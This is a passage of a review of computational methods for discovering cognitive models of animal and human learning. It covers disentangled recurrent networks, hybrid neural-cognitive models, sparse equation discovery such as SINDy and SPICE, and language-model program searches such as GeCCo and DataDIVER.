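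The click task gives some reason to take an extra variable seriously. One network fitted to rats' choices in that task used a single variable to keep a running total of the clicks. The total drifted back towards zero between clicks and seemed to have no bound. Another network, trained with a different penalty, had a second variable that dropped after a click from either side and then gradually recovered. While it was low, further clicks had less effect on the total. Cognitive models of this task often include such sensory adaptation, so the second variable matches a process that researchers already had reasons to believe in.

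### Monkeys playing against a computer

The method is more useful when researchers don't already have a good model. In *Discovering cognitive models in a competitive mixed-strategy game*, Liu, Miller and Seo (2024) applied it to three monkeys playing matching pennies. On each trial, the monkey and a computer both choose left or right, and the monkey gets juice if the choices match. The computer looks for patterns in the monkey's recent choices and rewards and exploits them, so the theoretically optimal strategy is to choose at random.

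The monkeys' choices were related to their own and the computer's choices over several past trials, but the trial just before had much less influence or none. Q-learning with forgetting does not fit this pattern well, because it gives the latest outcome the most influence and older ones progressively less. The disentangled networks predicted the monkeys' choices better than Q-learning did. When the fitted networks played against the same computer algorithms, they also came closer than the Q-learner to reproducing how each monkey's choices depended on past trials.

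One monkey's network had four latent variables:

- The first slowly accumulated the monkey's own choices.
- The second moved towards left after a rewarded left choice or an unrewarded right choice, and towards right in the opposite cases. In this game, that amounts to tracking the computer's choices.
- The third tracked the monkey's own choices too, but quickly, and it reset towards zero when the monkey switched sides.
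- The fourth read the third and the last reward. After a run of choices on one side, it pushed the monkey to switch, especially if the last choice had failed.

The slow variables therefore produce habits that the computer could exploit, and the fast ones break up the resulting runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that this mixture is adaptive, because habits take little effort and the fast variables make them harder to exploit. They had not yet tested this. A direct test would be to remove the fourth variable from the network and see whether the computer then wins more often, and they planned to perturb the variables in this way.

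### Adding dopamine, reaction times and brain scans

Three studies from 2025 extend the method beyond choices. Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, used recordings of dopamine activity from mice playing a two-armed bandit. They trained the network to predict choices, then froze it and trained an extra readout that used the latent variables, the choice and the reward to predict the dopamine response to each outcome.

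In this study, a hand-built form of Q-learning with forgetting predicted choices better than the network did on the same data, with a normalised likelihood of 0.617 against 0.602 (chance is 0.5). The network predicted dopamine slightly better, with a mean squared error of 1.655, compared with 1.672 for a version of the Q-learner fitted only to dopamine and 2.218 for a baseline that ignored past trials. The rat result therefore doesn't generalise to every dataset, and a network that can express Q-learning may still predict choices less well than a Q-learning model.

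The dopamine readout used the same latent variables as the choice readout, which Jain and colleagues interpret as evidence of shared computations. But the training procedure made this outcome likely. The researchers froze the network after it learned to predict choices, so the dopamine data could not change it, and any variable that had closed by then would probably have stored little about past trials. If dopamine depends on something that choices do not, this procedure would have had difficulty finding it.

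In *Uncovering the Structure of Trial-to-Trial Variability in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Hoxha and Urai (2025) extended the network to predict reaction times as well as choices. They simulated a decision-maker that accumulates noisy evidence from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries. In one dataset, each choice shifted the starting point slightly, and the shifts added up over trials. In another, only the previous choice biased the rate of accumulation. The network captured each effect in a single latent variable and learned how that variable was updated. The method could help explain why people and animals respond differently to identical stimuli, but the researchers had not yet tried it on real data.

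In *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization*, Zhu and Kimmel (2025) extended this approach to how people learn an abstract rule and apply it to new cases. They scanned the brains of 41 people doing a task with hidden structure at several timescales. They first trained the network on choices simulated from a hand-built model based on the successor representation, which stores how often each state is likely to lead to each other state in future. They then continued training it on the participants' choices. The network reproduced how people learned and how they applied the task's structure to new instances. A small set of its latent variables matched that structure, and their values on each trial can now serve as predictions about brain activity.

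Pretraining makes the method feasible with data from only 41 people, but it weakens the claim that the network discovered its variables in those data. The simulated choices came from a model that already assumed certain variables, and the later training may have adjusted those variables without replacing them. Pretraining a second network on choices simulated from a different hand-built model would test this. If both networks ended up with the same latent variables, those variables would be more likely to have come from the human data.

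### Choosing experiments that separate the models

The method's newest application, *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026), starts from the method's need for data. It uses disagreement between disentangled networks to decide which experiment to run next. Each experiment is a sequence of bandit trials, with a table that fixes whether each option gives a reward on each trial.

The program begins with the results of two random experiments. In each cycle, it fits networks at 32 values of λ, with four random starts for each. It then picks a small set, favouring networks that predict held-out experiments well. The penalty caused uncertainty about the rat, but it is useful here because different values of λ produce different hypotheses. The program next searches for the table of rewards on which the chosen networks' predictions differ most. It starts from random tables and flips one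 entry at a time, keeping a change only if the difference grows. Finally, it runs the experiment on the agent, adds the result to the data and begins again.

The measure of disagreement is how much more probable each network's simulated choices are under that network than under the others. A trial contributes about 0.44 nats if one network gives option A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, and nothing if both give it the same probability.

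The resulting experiments have an unusual structure. To distinguish two Q-learners with learning rates of 0.2 and 0.05, the program rewarded only one option, then both, then only the other, then both again, and finally only the first. It also omitted isolated rewards within these blocks. The blocks changed roughly when the two learners' preferences became similar, and they were shorter when the program compared faster learners.

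After 100 such experiments, the networks had recovered the correct variables and connections in all eight runs, both for a Q-learner and for a leaky actor-critic. With random rewards, this took 1,000 experiments. However, the agents were simulated and followed fixed rules of kinds that the disentangled network was already known to recover. An animal's strategy may change over 100 experiments, and the networks may be unable to represent its true structure.

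Éltető and colleagues also let ordinary gated networks of 1 to 32 units choose the experiments, then fitted disentangled networks to the results. The final models predicted new experiments almost as well, with a small but significant difference. Most of the gain in efficiency therefore seems to come from disagreement between flexible models, and the disentangled networks seem to matter mainly for interpreting the data afterwards.

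As an example of an experiment designed by experts, the researchers also used the kind of drifting reward probabilities that the 20 rats had faced. With these rewards, the networks needed 1,000 experiments to recover the Q-learner's structure in every run, and they never recovered the actor-critic's structure that consistently. The 2023 test did recover an actor-critic from 1,000 sessions with drifting rewards, so such data can be enough, but not reliably. If a rat's latent variables affect each other's updates, as the three-variable network suggests, the rewards it faced may not have been varied enough to show how.

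## Cognitive models with some equations replaced by networks

A disentangled network learns both the structure of a strategy and the rules inside it, but researchers can instead fix the structure in advance. They take a cognitive model, keep its variables and the way they combine, and replace one equation with a network that can learn almost any function of the same inputs. If this hybrid model predicts held-out choices better than the original, the old equation was too restrictive. If it doesn't, the problem is probably in another part of the model. The researchers can then replace another equation or add an input, and continue until they have an ordinary recurrent network.

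### Freeing the equations for a gamble

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for choices between two gambles. They collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Each problem stated the payoffs and their probabilities, so participants did not have to learn them.

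Expected utility theory converts each payoff into a utility before weighting it by its probability. Suppose someone must choose between a 50% chance of £10 and a certain £4. The gamble has the higher expected value, at £5. But if utility is the square root of the payoff, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 3.16 = 1.58 and the certain £4 is worth 2, so the theory favours the £4. Economists have proposed many formulas for utility. Peterson and colleagues replaced the formula with a network and kept the rest of the theory. The network turns one payoff into one utility, so what it learned can be plotted as a single curve.

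This model predicted the gamble that most people chose in 81.41% of problems. Letting a second network convert the probabilities as well raised the figure to 82.33%. A network that took in both gambles together, with no theory built in, reached 84.81%. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. The researchers then tested more limited forms of dependence. Letting a payoff's utility depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble improved predictions only slightly, but letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles improved them markedly.

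With that clue, the researchers built a simpler model that mixes two utility curves and two probability curves in proportions that depend on the problem. It reached 84.15%, and its curves resemble those of classic theories. For example, one utility curve gives losses more weight than gains. The hybrids had shown which part of the theory needed to change, so the researchers could change it in a form that people can read. But the method needs a lot of data. With datasets the size of earlier ones, theories written by people predicted better than the networks.

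The results also depend on where the data come from. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared these online choices with choices from laboratory experiments. They scored networks on how well they predicted the share of people choosing each gamble. A network trained on the laboratory data had a typical error of 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems but 17 on the online ones. When one gamble was clearly better, the online participants chose it less consistently than the laboratory participants did. When the researchers added noise to the laboratory network's predictions and assumed that some online participants were guessing, its error on the online problems fell to 12 points, close to the 11 points of a network trained on the online data. For problems with a clearly worse gamble, the readable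 model of Peterson and colleagues uses a fixed probability of choosing that gamble, which may partly reflect people who were not paying attention.

### A ladder of models for a learning task

A model of learning also has to specify what a person carries from one trial to the next. In *Predictive and Interpretable*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023) first tried hybrids on a public dataset in which 965 people played a four-option bandit with one of three sets of payouts. Some results changed when the data changed slightly, and the most flexible networks were still improving as the researchers added participants.

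For their 2026 study, Eckstein and colleagues therefore collected a larger and more varied dataset, with 862 participants and 617,871 valid trials. On each trial, a participant chose one of four options and received between 1 and 100 points. Each option's average payout drifted in random steps with a standard deviation of 2.8 points and a slight pull towards 50. Individual payouts varied around that average with a standard deviation of 4 points. A block lasted 150 trials, and every participant faced a new set of payouts in each block.

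The researchers compared 48 variants of Q-learning to find the best hand-built model. The best variant has a reward part and a choice part. The reward part is the usual Q-learning update for the chosen option, with a small constant offset, and all values gradually decay towards their starting level. The choice part adds a bonus or a penalty to whichever option the person chose last. Softmax turns the sum of the two parts into probabilities. The model's six parameters are the same for all participants. The researchers selected it by its score on the test data, so the comparison with the networks slightly favours it.

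| Model | Inputs to the reward part | Inputs to the choice part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-built model | Latest reward, old value of the chosen option | Last choice | 60.6% |
| Free update rules | The same | The same | 60.8% |
| Added context | The same, plus the old values of all four options | Last choice, old choice tendencies for all four options | 65.4% |
| Added memory | Latest reward, a hidden state | Last choice, a separate hidden state | 68.3% |
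| Unrestricted network | Reward, choice and one hidden state, all together | No separate part | 68.3% |

Eckstein and colleagues describe the scores as the percentage of choices predicted, but each score is a normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the choices actually made. Miller and colleagues used the same measure for their rats. A model that gave two choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score 60%. Chance is 25%. The gap between 60.6% and 68.3% compounds over trials, so at these averages the unrestricted network makes a block of 150 choices about 60 million times more probable than the hand-built model does.

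### Why the smallest step is informative

In the second model, networks replace the equations for the chosen option's value and for the effect of the last choice. The value network could have learned that large rewards count disproportionately, or that the learning rate depends on how good the option already seems. It gained only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance (P = 0.12). Plots of the rule it learned show nearly straight lines, as in Q-learning.

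If a hand-written equation fails, someone may still find a better one. A flexible network with the same inputs tests a family of equations at once, including those that nobody has proposed. The network did not improve the predictions, which suggests that the hand-built model combines its inputs about as well as possible, and that the gap of 7.5 points to the unrestricted network comes from information that those inputs don't contain. No change to the update rule can recover an event that the model no longer stores, which suggests that the missing information is something people remember.

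The family does not include all incremental learners, however. The forgetting rule was still hand-written, and the choice part received only the last choice. The two-trace learner from earlier sections would fall outside it, because that learner's choice trace keeps 20% of its value from trial to trial. A model with a longer choice trace might have closed part of the gap while remaining simple and incremental.

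Eckstein and colleagues next added context, because the effect of a 50-point reward might depend on whether the other options seemed to be worth 10 points or 90. But in this version the choice part also receives its own earlier output, so it can accumulate a record of many past choices. Some of the 4.6-point gain may therefore come from a longer memory for choices rather than from comparisons between options. The researchers report that both parts of the model contributed to the gain.

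In the fourth model, the action values no longer have to serve as the memory. Each part has a hidden state of its own, which can store any summary of past rewards or past choices. This brought the score level with that of the unrestricted network (P = 0.75), even though several restrictions remained:

- The reward part never receives the identity of the chosen option, and the choice part never receives the reward.
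- The same rule sets the value of every option.
- The values of unchosen options decay exponentially.
- The two parts affect the choice only through their sum.

Removing these restrictions did not improve the predictions, so as far as these data can show, people's use of past rewards and their use of past choices can be modelled separately. The unrestricted network's advantage over the hand-built model grew with the amount of training data, so a larger dataset might reveal an interaction between the two. A network with memory can also infer whose choices it is predicting, but Eckstein and colleagues report analyses that rule this out as the explanation for their main results.

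### What the memory model learned

The reward part of the memory model has this form:

s ← tanh(Ws + wr + b)

Q(chosen) ← v · s + d

Here s is the hidden state, r is the latest reward, and the other letters are weights and offsets that the network learns. The old value of the chosen option does not appear in the equation, so the model calculates no prediction error and the new value replaces the old one. The new value increases with the reward along a roughly S-shaped curve.

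The model lacks a prediction error partly because the researchers removed the old value from its inputs. Even without that value, it predicted as well as the unrestricted network. The hidden state generally can't reconstruct the value of a particular option, because it receives rewards with no record of which option each one came from. During a long run on one option, though, the recent rewards all come from that option.

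The researchers fed invented sequences of rewards to the trained reward part to see what the hidden state does. The same reward, repeated from the start of a block, produced a lower value on early trials than on later ones. A simulated participant would therefore tend to switch more at first and settle on good options later. In another test, they gave the network 150 identical rewards and then a new one. The value of the new reward depended heavily on whether the earlier rewards had been high or low, and this effect took up to several dozen trials to disappear.

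They also ran the model on each participant's real choices and calculated the principal components of the hidden state, the directions in which it varied most. The first component changes the steepness of the S-shaped curve, so the researchers interpret it as sensitivity to reward. When the component is high, a small difference in points makes a large difference to the option's value. The component rises slightly after large rewards and falls slightly after small ones. Consistent with this interpretation, when the component was high, participants were more likely to repeat a choice that had earned many points and less likely to repeat one that had earned few.

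The first component also predicted response times, which the model had never received. People responded faster when the component was high, even after the analysis accounted for trial and block number. The pattern also held when the researchers measured the component and response times relative to each participant's average in a block. The result therefore doesn't just reflect practice or a difference between quick and slow people. It is good evidence that the component tracks something real about a person's state, but weaker evidence that it tracks reward sensitivity, because the component rises after large rewards and people might speed up during a profitable stretch for other reasons. Comparing the component with a plain average of recent rewards would help separate these explanations.

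Some of the other components depended on only the last few rewards, and some on the whole history, from which a person could judge how generous the block has been and whether it is getting better or worse. These patterns appeared in several separately trained copies of the model, and again when the researchers simulated choices from the model and fitted a new copy to them.

### Rising rewards, long runs and cycles

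A held-out score measures how well a model predicts each choice given the person's real history, but not whether the model would behave like a person if it made its own choices. To test this, Eckstein and colleagues had the models play the same 4,134 blocks as the participants, without access to the participants' choices.

The first check concerned people who had chosen the same option twice in a row. Suppose the option paid 80 points and then 60, or 40 points and then 60. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 50 would value the option at 62.5 in the first case and 52.5 in the second, so it would be more likely to choose it again after the fall in reward. For the same latest reward, people were instead more likely to choose the option again if the reward had risen. The hand-built model and the one with free update rules both predicted the wrong direction, while the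 models with context or memory predicted the right one.

The preference for rising rewards was poorly suited to the task, because a rise in an option's payout was no reason to expect another. Given the sizes of the drift and the noise, the best estimate of a repeatedly chosen option's average moves about 49% of the way towards each new payout. An ideal learner would therefore update incrementally, much like the Q-learner in the example. A network trained to maximise points might well learn that rule, which would make it a poor model of these participants.

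The other checks concerned the order of choices. People tended to choose the same option many times in a row, and occasionally cycled through all four options in four trials. The researchers also measured how much more a standard compression program shortened a sequence of choices than a random sequence of the same length. A higher number means the choices had more regular patterns.

| Measure | People | Added memory | Added context | Free update rules |
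|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average run on one option (trials) | 6.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Average number of cycles | 5.37 | 4.62 | 3.87 | 2.68 |
| Compressibility (random = 1) | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 1.45 |

The memory model came closest to people on all three measures, although it still produced significantly fewer cycles. It was also the only hybrid in which the influence of past trials faded slowly and unevenly, as it did in people. These checks make it less likely that the memory model predicts well for reasons unrelated to how people behave.

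### How much of the model a person can read

The memory model has two parts. One turns rewards into values, the other turns past choices into a tendency to repeat or switch, and the sum of their outputs determines the next choice. Because the reward part has a single output, an analyst can plot how it responds to any reward in any state.

The hidden states are harder to read. The reward part is a recurrent network of 32 units with more than a thousand weights, so the hybrid still contains a network that needs interpreting, though a smaller one. Principal components are ranked by how much the activity varies along them, but a direction with little variance can still matter for choice, as it did in the mouse cortex. Later components of the memory model changed the steepness, range and position of the curve, so the components don't correspond neatly to separate psychological quantities. However,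 Eckstein and colleagues tested their interpretation by injecting activity along individual components and observing how the values changed, which is stronger evidence than correlation.

The choice part is a second recurrent network, and it may account for more of the behaviour than the reward part. In the 2023 study, a network that received only past choices predicted people's behaviour better than one that received only past rewards. The researchers suggest this could reflect exploration or a lack of engagement with the task.

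The memory model is therefore best read as describing the kind of strategy people use. It shows which information must be kept separate and which must be remembered, but it doesn't supply update equations that a researcher could write down and fit to one person. Peterson and colleagues had gone further with their mixture of readable curves, though gambles are easier to model because they have no hidden state that changes over time.

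### Does this rule out incremental learning?

Eckstein and colleagues conclude that their results call into question a whole class of models based on incrementally updated reward predictions. The evidence against that class is strong for this task, if the class includes only models in which a person remembers just a few action values and the last choice. They also tried versions in which surprising outcomes raise the learning rate. These did slightly better than the best hand-built model but far worse than the unrestricted network.

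The memory model still includes incremental learning. The values of unchosen options decay gradually, and the first component of the hidden state adds up rewards in small, almost linear steps. The model gradually updates a general memory of rewards but overwrites the value of the chosen option.

The scores also don't show that people overwrite the chosen option's old value. In the 2023 study's hybrids, a network instead adds an adjustment to that value, and some of these hybrids, when given memory, fitted people's behavior about as well as a fully general network. Adding an adjustment is hard to distinguish from overwriting, because an adjustment equal to the new value minus the old one has the same effect.

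*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It used the same human data but searched for models written as short computer programs. At first, the programs seemed to update the chosen option's value by a prediction error. When the researchers removed parts of the rule, they found that it could be simplified to replacing the old value with the latest reward. The values of the other options moved gradually towards a running average of recent rewards.

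This combination can explain the preference for rising rewards. The chosen option is worth 60 whether it paid 80 and then 60 or 40 and then 60. But the 80 raises the other options' values, leaving them higher than they are after the 40, so the person is more likely to stay after 40 and then 60. The rule predicts that people are more likely to repeat a choice when its latest reward was high and its earlier rewards were low. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data. Their best programs still scored 0.9 points below a recurrent network, so the rule is probably incomplete. The two studies share a dataset and several researchers, including Eckstein, so the second is not a fully independent replication.

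*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) offers more independent support. Collins reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants using hand-built models. The model that best explained learning combined a fast process based on working memory with a slower, habit-like process, and neither behaved like standard reinforcement learning.

Overwriting suits the drifting bandit because one payout is a fairly accurate measure of an option's current average. In a bandit that gives either a reward or nothing, the latest outcome is a much less accurate measure. A learner that overwrote its estimates would value an option that pays out 70% of the time at 1 after a reward and 0 after a failure, discarding most of what it had seen. The conclusion may therefore not extend to the tasks in which researchers most often use Q-learning. In data from fruit flies choosing between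 two odours with all-or-nothing rewards, the programs of Kasenberg and colleagues kept an update driven by prediction errors, with a learning rate that changed over time.

The most useful kind of added flexibility may also differ between tasks. *Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Reveal Flexible Context-Dependent Information Processing in Reversal Learning* applied the method to people doing a task in which reward probabilities changed. A hybrid with added context outperformed classical reinforcement learning and reproduced how people behaved around reversals. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* reports that, of several variants, the context model best predicted the behavior of both people and other primates. In that model, action values still carry the memory of past rewards, but the update for one option can depend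 on the values of the others.

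## Turning learned behaviour into equations and short programs

Even the best hybrid model contains a network that someone has to interpret. Researchers can translate that network into equations after training, or they can search directly for formulas or computer programs that predict the choices and use a network only as a benchmark.

### Separate modules and participant embeddings

*Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* introduces SPICE, a method that trains a recurrent network to predict people's choices, then looks for short equations that describe how the network's latent variables change from trial to trial.

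An ordinary recurrent network would be hard to translate because its units usually mix several variables. Rotating the two-trace learner, for example, increases the number of terms in each update from two to four. SPICE limits such mixing by giving each latent variable its own small networks, or modules, much as a hybrid model does. The tutorial *Implementing Weinhardt et al. (2024)* uses new modules to add a habit of repeating choices to a model that learns from rewards. These modules raise an option's habit value when the participant chooses that option and lower it when the participant stops. The model adds this value to the score that determines the next choice.

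SPICE also learns an embedding for each participant, a short list of numbers that lets one network make different predictions for different people. After training, SPICE replaces the modules with equations and keeps the rest of the architecture. The equations can differ between people in both their terms and their coefficients. If researchers already trust part of a model, such as the prediction error, the tutorial *Working with Hardcoded Equations* recommends writing that equation by hand and leaving only the unknown parts for the network to learn.

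The modules make equations easier to find, but they fix in advance which latent variables exist. SPICE can be used to discover how a habit grows and fades only after a researcher has given it a habit variable.

### How sparse regression chooses its terms

SPICE finds the equations using sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), a method popular in physics and engineering. The researcher supplies a library of candidate terms, and a regression predicts a variable's next value from a weighted sum of them. Ordinary regression gives most terms some weight, as *Discovering Dynamical Laws for Speech Gestures* explains, so SINDy looks for a good fit with as few terms as possible.

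Take the reward trace, v ← 0.7v + 0.3sr, and a library of six terms: 1, v, s, r, sr and v². If a module has learned the rule almost perfectly, the first regression might give:

v ← 0.01 + 0.68v + 0.02s − 0.01r + 0.29sr + 0.03v²

A common procedure deletes every term with a coefficient smaller than some threshold, such as 0.05, then fits the remaining terms again. It repeats these steps until there are no terms left to delete. Here only v and sr remain, and the second fit brings their coefficients closer to 0.7 and 0.3.

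The threshold can also delete a real term. A slow learner with the rule v ← 0.97v + 0.03sr would lose its reward term and seem not to learn. The same could happen to the original learner if the network stored v at a tenth of the size, because the coefficient of sr would fall from 0.3 to 0.03. A larger readout weight would keep its choices the same.

Noise in the latent variable causes a different error. If the learner chooses at random and half of its choices earn a reward, v has a standard deviation of about 0.30. If the network's estimate of v also has an independent random error on each trial, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the regression lowers the coefficient of v from 0.7 to about 0.56, so the learner seems to lose 44% of its memory per trial instead of 30%. More trials with equally noisy estimates would not remove this bias.

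A missing term can change the psychological meaning of the equation. If the library lacks sr but the other conditions stay the same, the regression on accurate values of v gives:

v ← 0.7v + 0.15s

This equation describes a learner that repeats its past choices whether or not they were rewarded. The only sign that the equation is wrong is its poor fit, because it misses the true update by 0.15 on every trial. Adding more terms to the library reduces this risk but creates other problems. For example, r is always 0 or 1, so r² equals r and no regression can tell them apart. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* also notes that SINDy needs the right state variables and cannot determine the equations when there are fewer data points than candidate terms.

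Lenfesty, Bhattacharyya and Wong-Lin (2024), in *Uncovering dynamical equations of stochastic decision models using data-driven SINDy algorithm*, applied SINDy to simulated decision-makers that accumulate noisy evidence. SINDy recovered the equations better when they fitted many trials together than when they fitted trials separately and averaged the coefficients. An early version of SPICE, described in *Computational discovery of human reinforcement learning dynamics from choice behavior*, used an ensemble of trained networks to cope with noisy choices.

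SPICE recovered the structure and parameters of known learning models in simulations. When applied to data from people doing a two-armed bandit task, it found equations that outperformed existing models. For participants with depression, the equations lacked a nonlinear part of exploration that regulates how flexibly people behave. This would be a difference in the kind of strategy, which a comparison of learning rates could not show. But the effect might only be weaker in depression, with a coefficient just below the threshold for deletion in that group and just above it in the other. Comparing the coefficients before any deletion would help to rule this out.

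### Learning rules from reported expectations

SPICE needs a network because action values are hidden. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by asking people to report their expectations. Participants saw 100 phones from a factory, one at a time, and after each one gave the probability that the next would work. The true probability drifted. The researchers ran SINDy on the reports of 455 people in one study and 177 in another.

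Both studies gave an equation of the same form. In the first, with r = 1 for a working phone, it was:

change in Q = 0.11r − 0.24Q²

In Q-learning, the change would be α(r − Q), and Q would keep approaching 1 if every phone worked. Under the new rule, Q stops rising at about 0.68, where the two terms cancel. Q would settle near 0.64 if 90% of phones worked, and near 0.21 if 10% did. The rule therefore implies that people underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

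The equation explained 20.4% of the variance in the first study, compared with 14.4% for the best Q-learning equation. In the second study, the figures were 19.6% and 17.4%. Some of this gain may come from having two coefficients instead of one. When the researchers let the exponent vary between people, it averaged about 1.5 in the first study and 1.4 in the second, so the square is an approximation.

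People whose report was above the stable point also tended to lower it after seeing a working phone, which Q-learning cannot explain. Noise in the reports could explain it, because an unusually high report is probably too high partly by chance, so the next one will tend to be lower whether or not the phone works.

In a second test, which did not depend on reports, the researchers replaced the Q-learning update with the quadratic one in published models of nine choice datasets. They compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is −2 times the log-likelihood plus ln n for each parameter, where n is the number of choices, and a lower value is better. The quadratic update improved the BIC in every dataset except one, a go/no-go task with only 20 participants. In one two-stage dataset, it changed a conclusion about planning. The original model showed no effect of higher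 stakes on how much people planned (P = 0.68), while the revised model showed that they planned less when stakes were higher (P = 0.004). An error in the learning rule can therefore distort estimates of other parts of a model.

LaFollette and colleagues describe their method as symbolic regression. *Learning dynamical systems from data* uses that term more narrowly, for searches that assemble new expressions, and calls selection from a fixed library sparse regression. By that definition, SINDy is sparse regression because it selects terms from a fixed library, whereas a search over computer programs can construct new ones.

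### Language models that write cognitive models

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch to search for programs. This tool repeatedly asks a large language model to improve on earlier programs, scores the results and uses the best as examples in later requests. The scoring is essential because, as *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* notes, language models on their own tend to make things up or fail to go beyond existing results.

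Each program receives the last choice, the last reward and its own memory, and returns probabilities for the next choice and an updated memory. The language model determines what the memory contains and what each parameter does, while a numerical optimiser sets the parameter values. The researchers developed the programs on data from half of the subjects and tested them on the other half. For people, rats and fruit flies, the programs predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive model for each species. Kasenberg and colleagues, a team that includes many of the same researchers, report that the programs still predicted choices less well than neural networks.

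Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, developed a faster method called GeCCo. Its prompt describes the task, lists some participants' choices, supplies a simple model as a template and asks for three new models. Standard software fits these to other participants, and the next prompt includes the best model so far. After ten rounds, the researchers test the best model on a third group. They ran GeCCo with three openly available language models, and its best results had a lower average BIC than the best published model on all four tasks:

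| Task | Best published model | Best GeCCo model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between products by expert ratings | 51.97 | 39.40 |
| Two-armed bandit, with both outcomes shown | 85.24 | 77.97 |
| Two-stage task | 437.38 | 432.47 |
| Learning with different memory loads | 275.2 | 267.25 |

The difference on the two-stage task was not significant. In the product task, four experts of known reliability rate two products. The published model estimates a separate weight for each expert, while GeCCo's model uses the stated reliabilities and a single discount parameter. The value of this parameter determines whether the modelled person follows the most reliable expert, weighs all four by reliability or counts them equally. Having three fewer parameters would improve the model's BIC by 13.8 points over 100 choices, which is more than the whole gap in the table. GeCCo may therefore have found a simpler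 description of these choices without predicting them more accurately.

Rmus and colleagues also tested GeCCo on simulated learners. It correctly identified a learner with two learning rates. For a learner that tended to repeat choices, it returned a rule in which values decay. The researchers regard this as a close match, but a psychologist would interpret a tendency to repeat choices differently from forgetting their values.

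### Programs selected for fit and then for simplicity

DataDIVER, the method of Kasenberg and colleagues, first searches for the program that predicts best, however long it is. It uses AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, and scores programs by normalised likelihood on five datasets. The table shows the average gain over a strong hand-built model, and the difference from the best recurrent network, in percentage points:

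| Dataset | Gain over hand-built model | Difference from recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four-option bandit | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, drifting bandit | 0.50 | Not significant |
| Fruit flies, two odours | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkeys, bandit with new images | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-stage task | 1.4 | 0.17 |

Programs can therefore match recurrent networks on this kind of data. The monkey result is a weaker comparison, since the network did worse there than even the hand-built model, probably because it had too little data.

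These programs were too long and repetitive to explain much, so a second search simplifies them. It rejects any program that scores below a set minimum and favours simpler code among the rest. Kasenberg and colleagues set the minimum at 50%, 75% or 90% of the way from the hand-built model's score to that of the best program. A language model then rewrites the winning program to make it more readable, and the software checks that the old and new versions give the same outputs for the same random inputs. The researchers found the programs from the 50% setting easy to understand, but often could not fully understand those from the 90% setting.

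For the human bandit task, two of the simplified programs contained an unusual habit rule, in which the tendency to repeat an option could drop to zero as soon as the person skipped it once. Standard models predict that the longer someone has stayed with an option, the more likely they are to return to it after one switch. In the data, the chance of returning rose for runs of up to about five choices, then fell. In simulations of the same task, the hand-built model's chance of returning kept rising, even though that model also learns from falling rewards. This suggests that the fall in the data is not just a result of people leaving long runs only when the option has clearly become worse.

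The rat programs give some support to a more tentative finding, that the learning systems interact. The hand-built model for the drifting bandit adds up three independent learning systems, but in the discovered programs the systems usually affected each other, as they did in the three-variable disentangled network that Miller and colleagues fitted to one rat. The two methods are very different, so this agreement makes it less likely that the interaction is a side effect of either one.

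### Fidelity to a network and fit to choices

Researchers who translate a network into equations need to check that the equations reproduce the network, a step that a direct search doesn't require. SPICE returns predictions from both, so researchers can compare them trial by trial. Close agreement shows that the translation is faithful, but the network may still describe the person inaccurately. If a person keeps 70% of a memory per trial and the network has learned 80%, a perfect translation will also give 80%. Researchers can correct this kind of error by keeping the form of the equation and refitting its coefficients to the person's choices, but refitting can't supply a missing variable.

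The network makes the search easier. Once it has supplied values for a latent variable, a regression can find the update rule in one step. A program search has only the choices to work from, so it must find how many variables there are, how they change and how they affect choice. DataDIVER ran each search for 100,000 steps.

A direct search can also reward programs that are not valid models. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a similar search, DisCo, which filters out programs that use random numbers or the choice they should predict, and removes redundant parameters. On the two-stage task, searches that started from a model-free learner reached an average BIC of 221 with both safeguards. Without either, the average was 158, but it varied widely between runs, and the lower score was misleading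 because some of the accepted programs broke the rules. When Kwon, Seo and Lee ran GeCCo on three tasks, only three of its five final models for each task were valid. Some had used the participant's response to predict that response, and others calculated the likelihood incorrectly. GeCCo lets the language model write the likelihood code, whereas DisCo keeps that code fixed.

SINDy also leaves out any process that its library cannot express, and researchers may not know how much that matters until they use the equations alone to make predictions. DataDIVER's minimum score limits in advance how much is lost, at least for the subjects used in the search, but the simplification may still remove a small effect that is psychologically important.

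*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) combines these approaches. It uses Centaur, a language model trained on a large collection of behavioural experiments, to find where a readable model predicts poorly. Another language model then proposes improvements. In a case study, the resulting models predicted behaviour as well as Centaur did. Centaur guides the search without having to be translated into equations or a program, although its faults as a benchmark could still mislead the search.

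### Measuring simplicity

Disentangled networks pay for complexity during training, while these methods mostly judge it in the finished formula or program. SINDy counts terms, and the BIC counts parameters. DataDIVER uses Halstead effort, an estimate of how much work a programmer would need to understand a piece of code. It is the product of two quantities:

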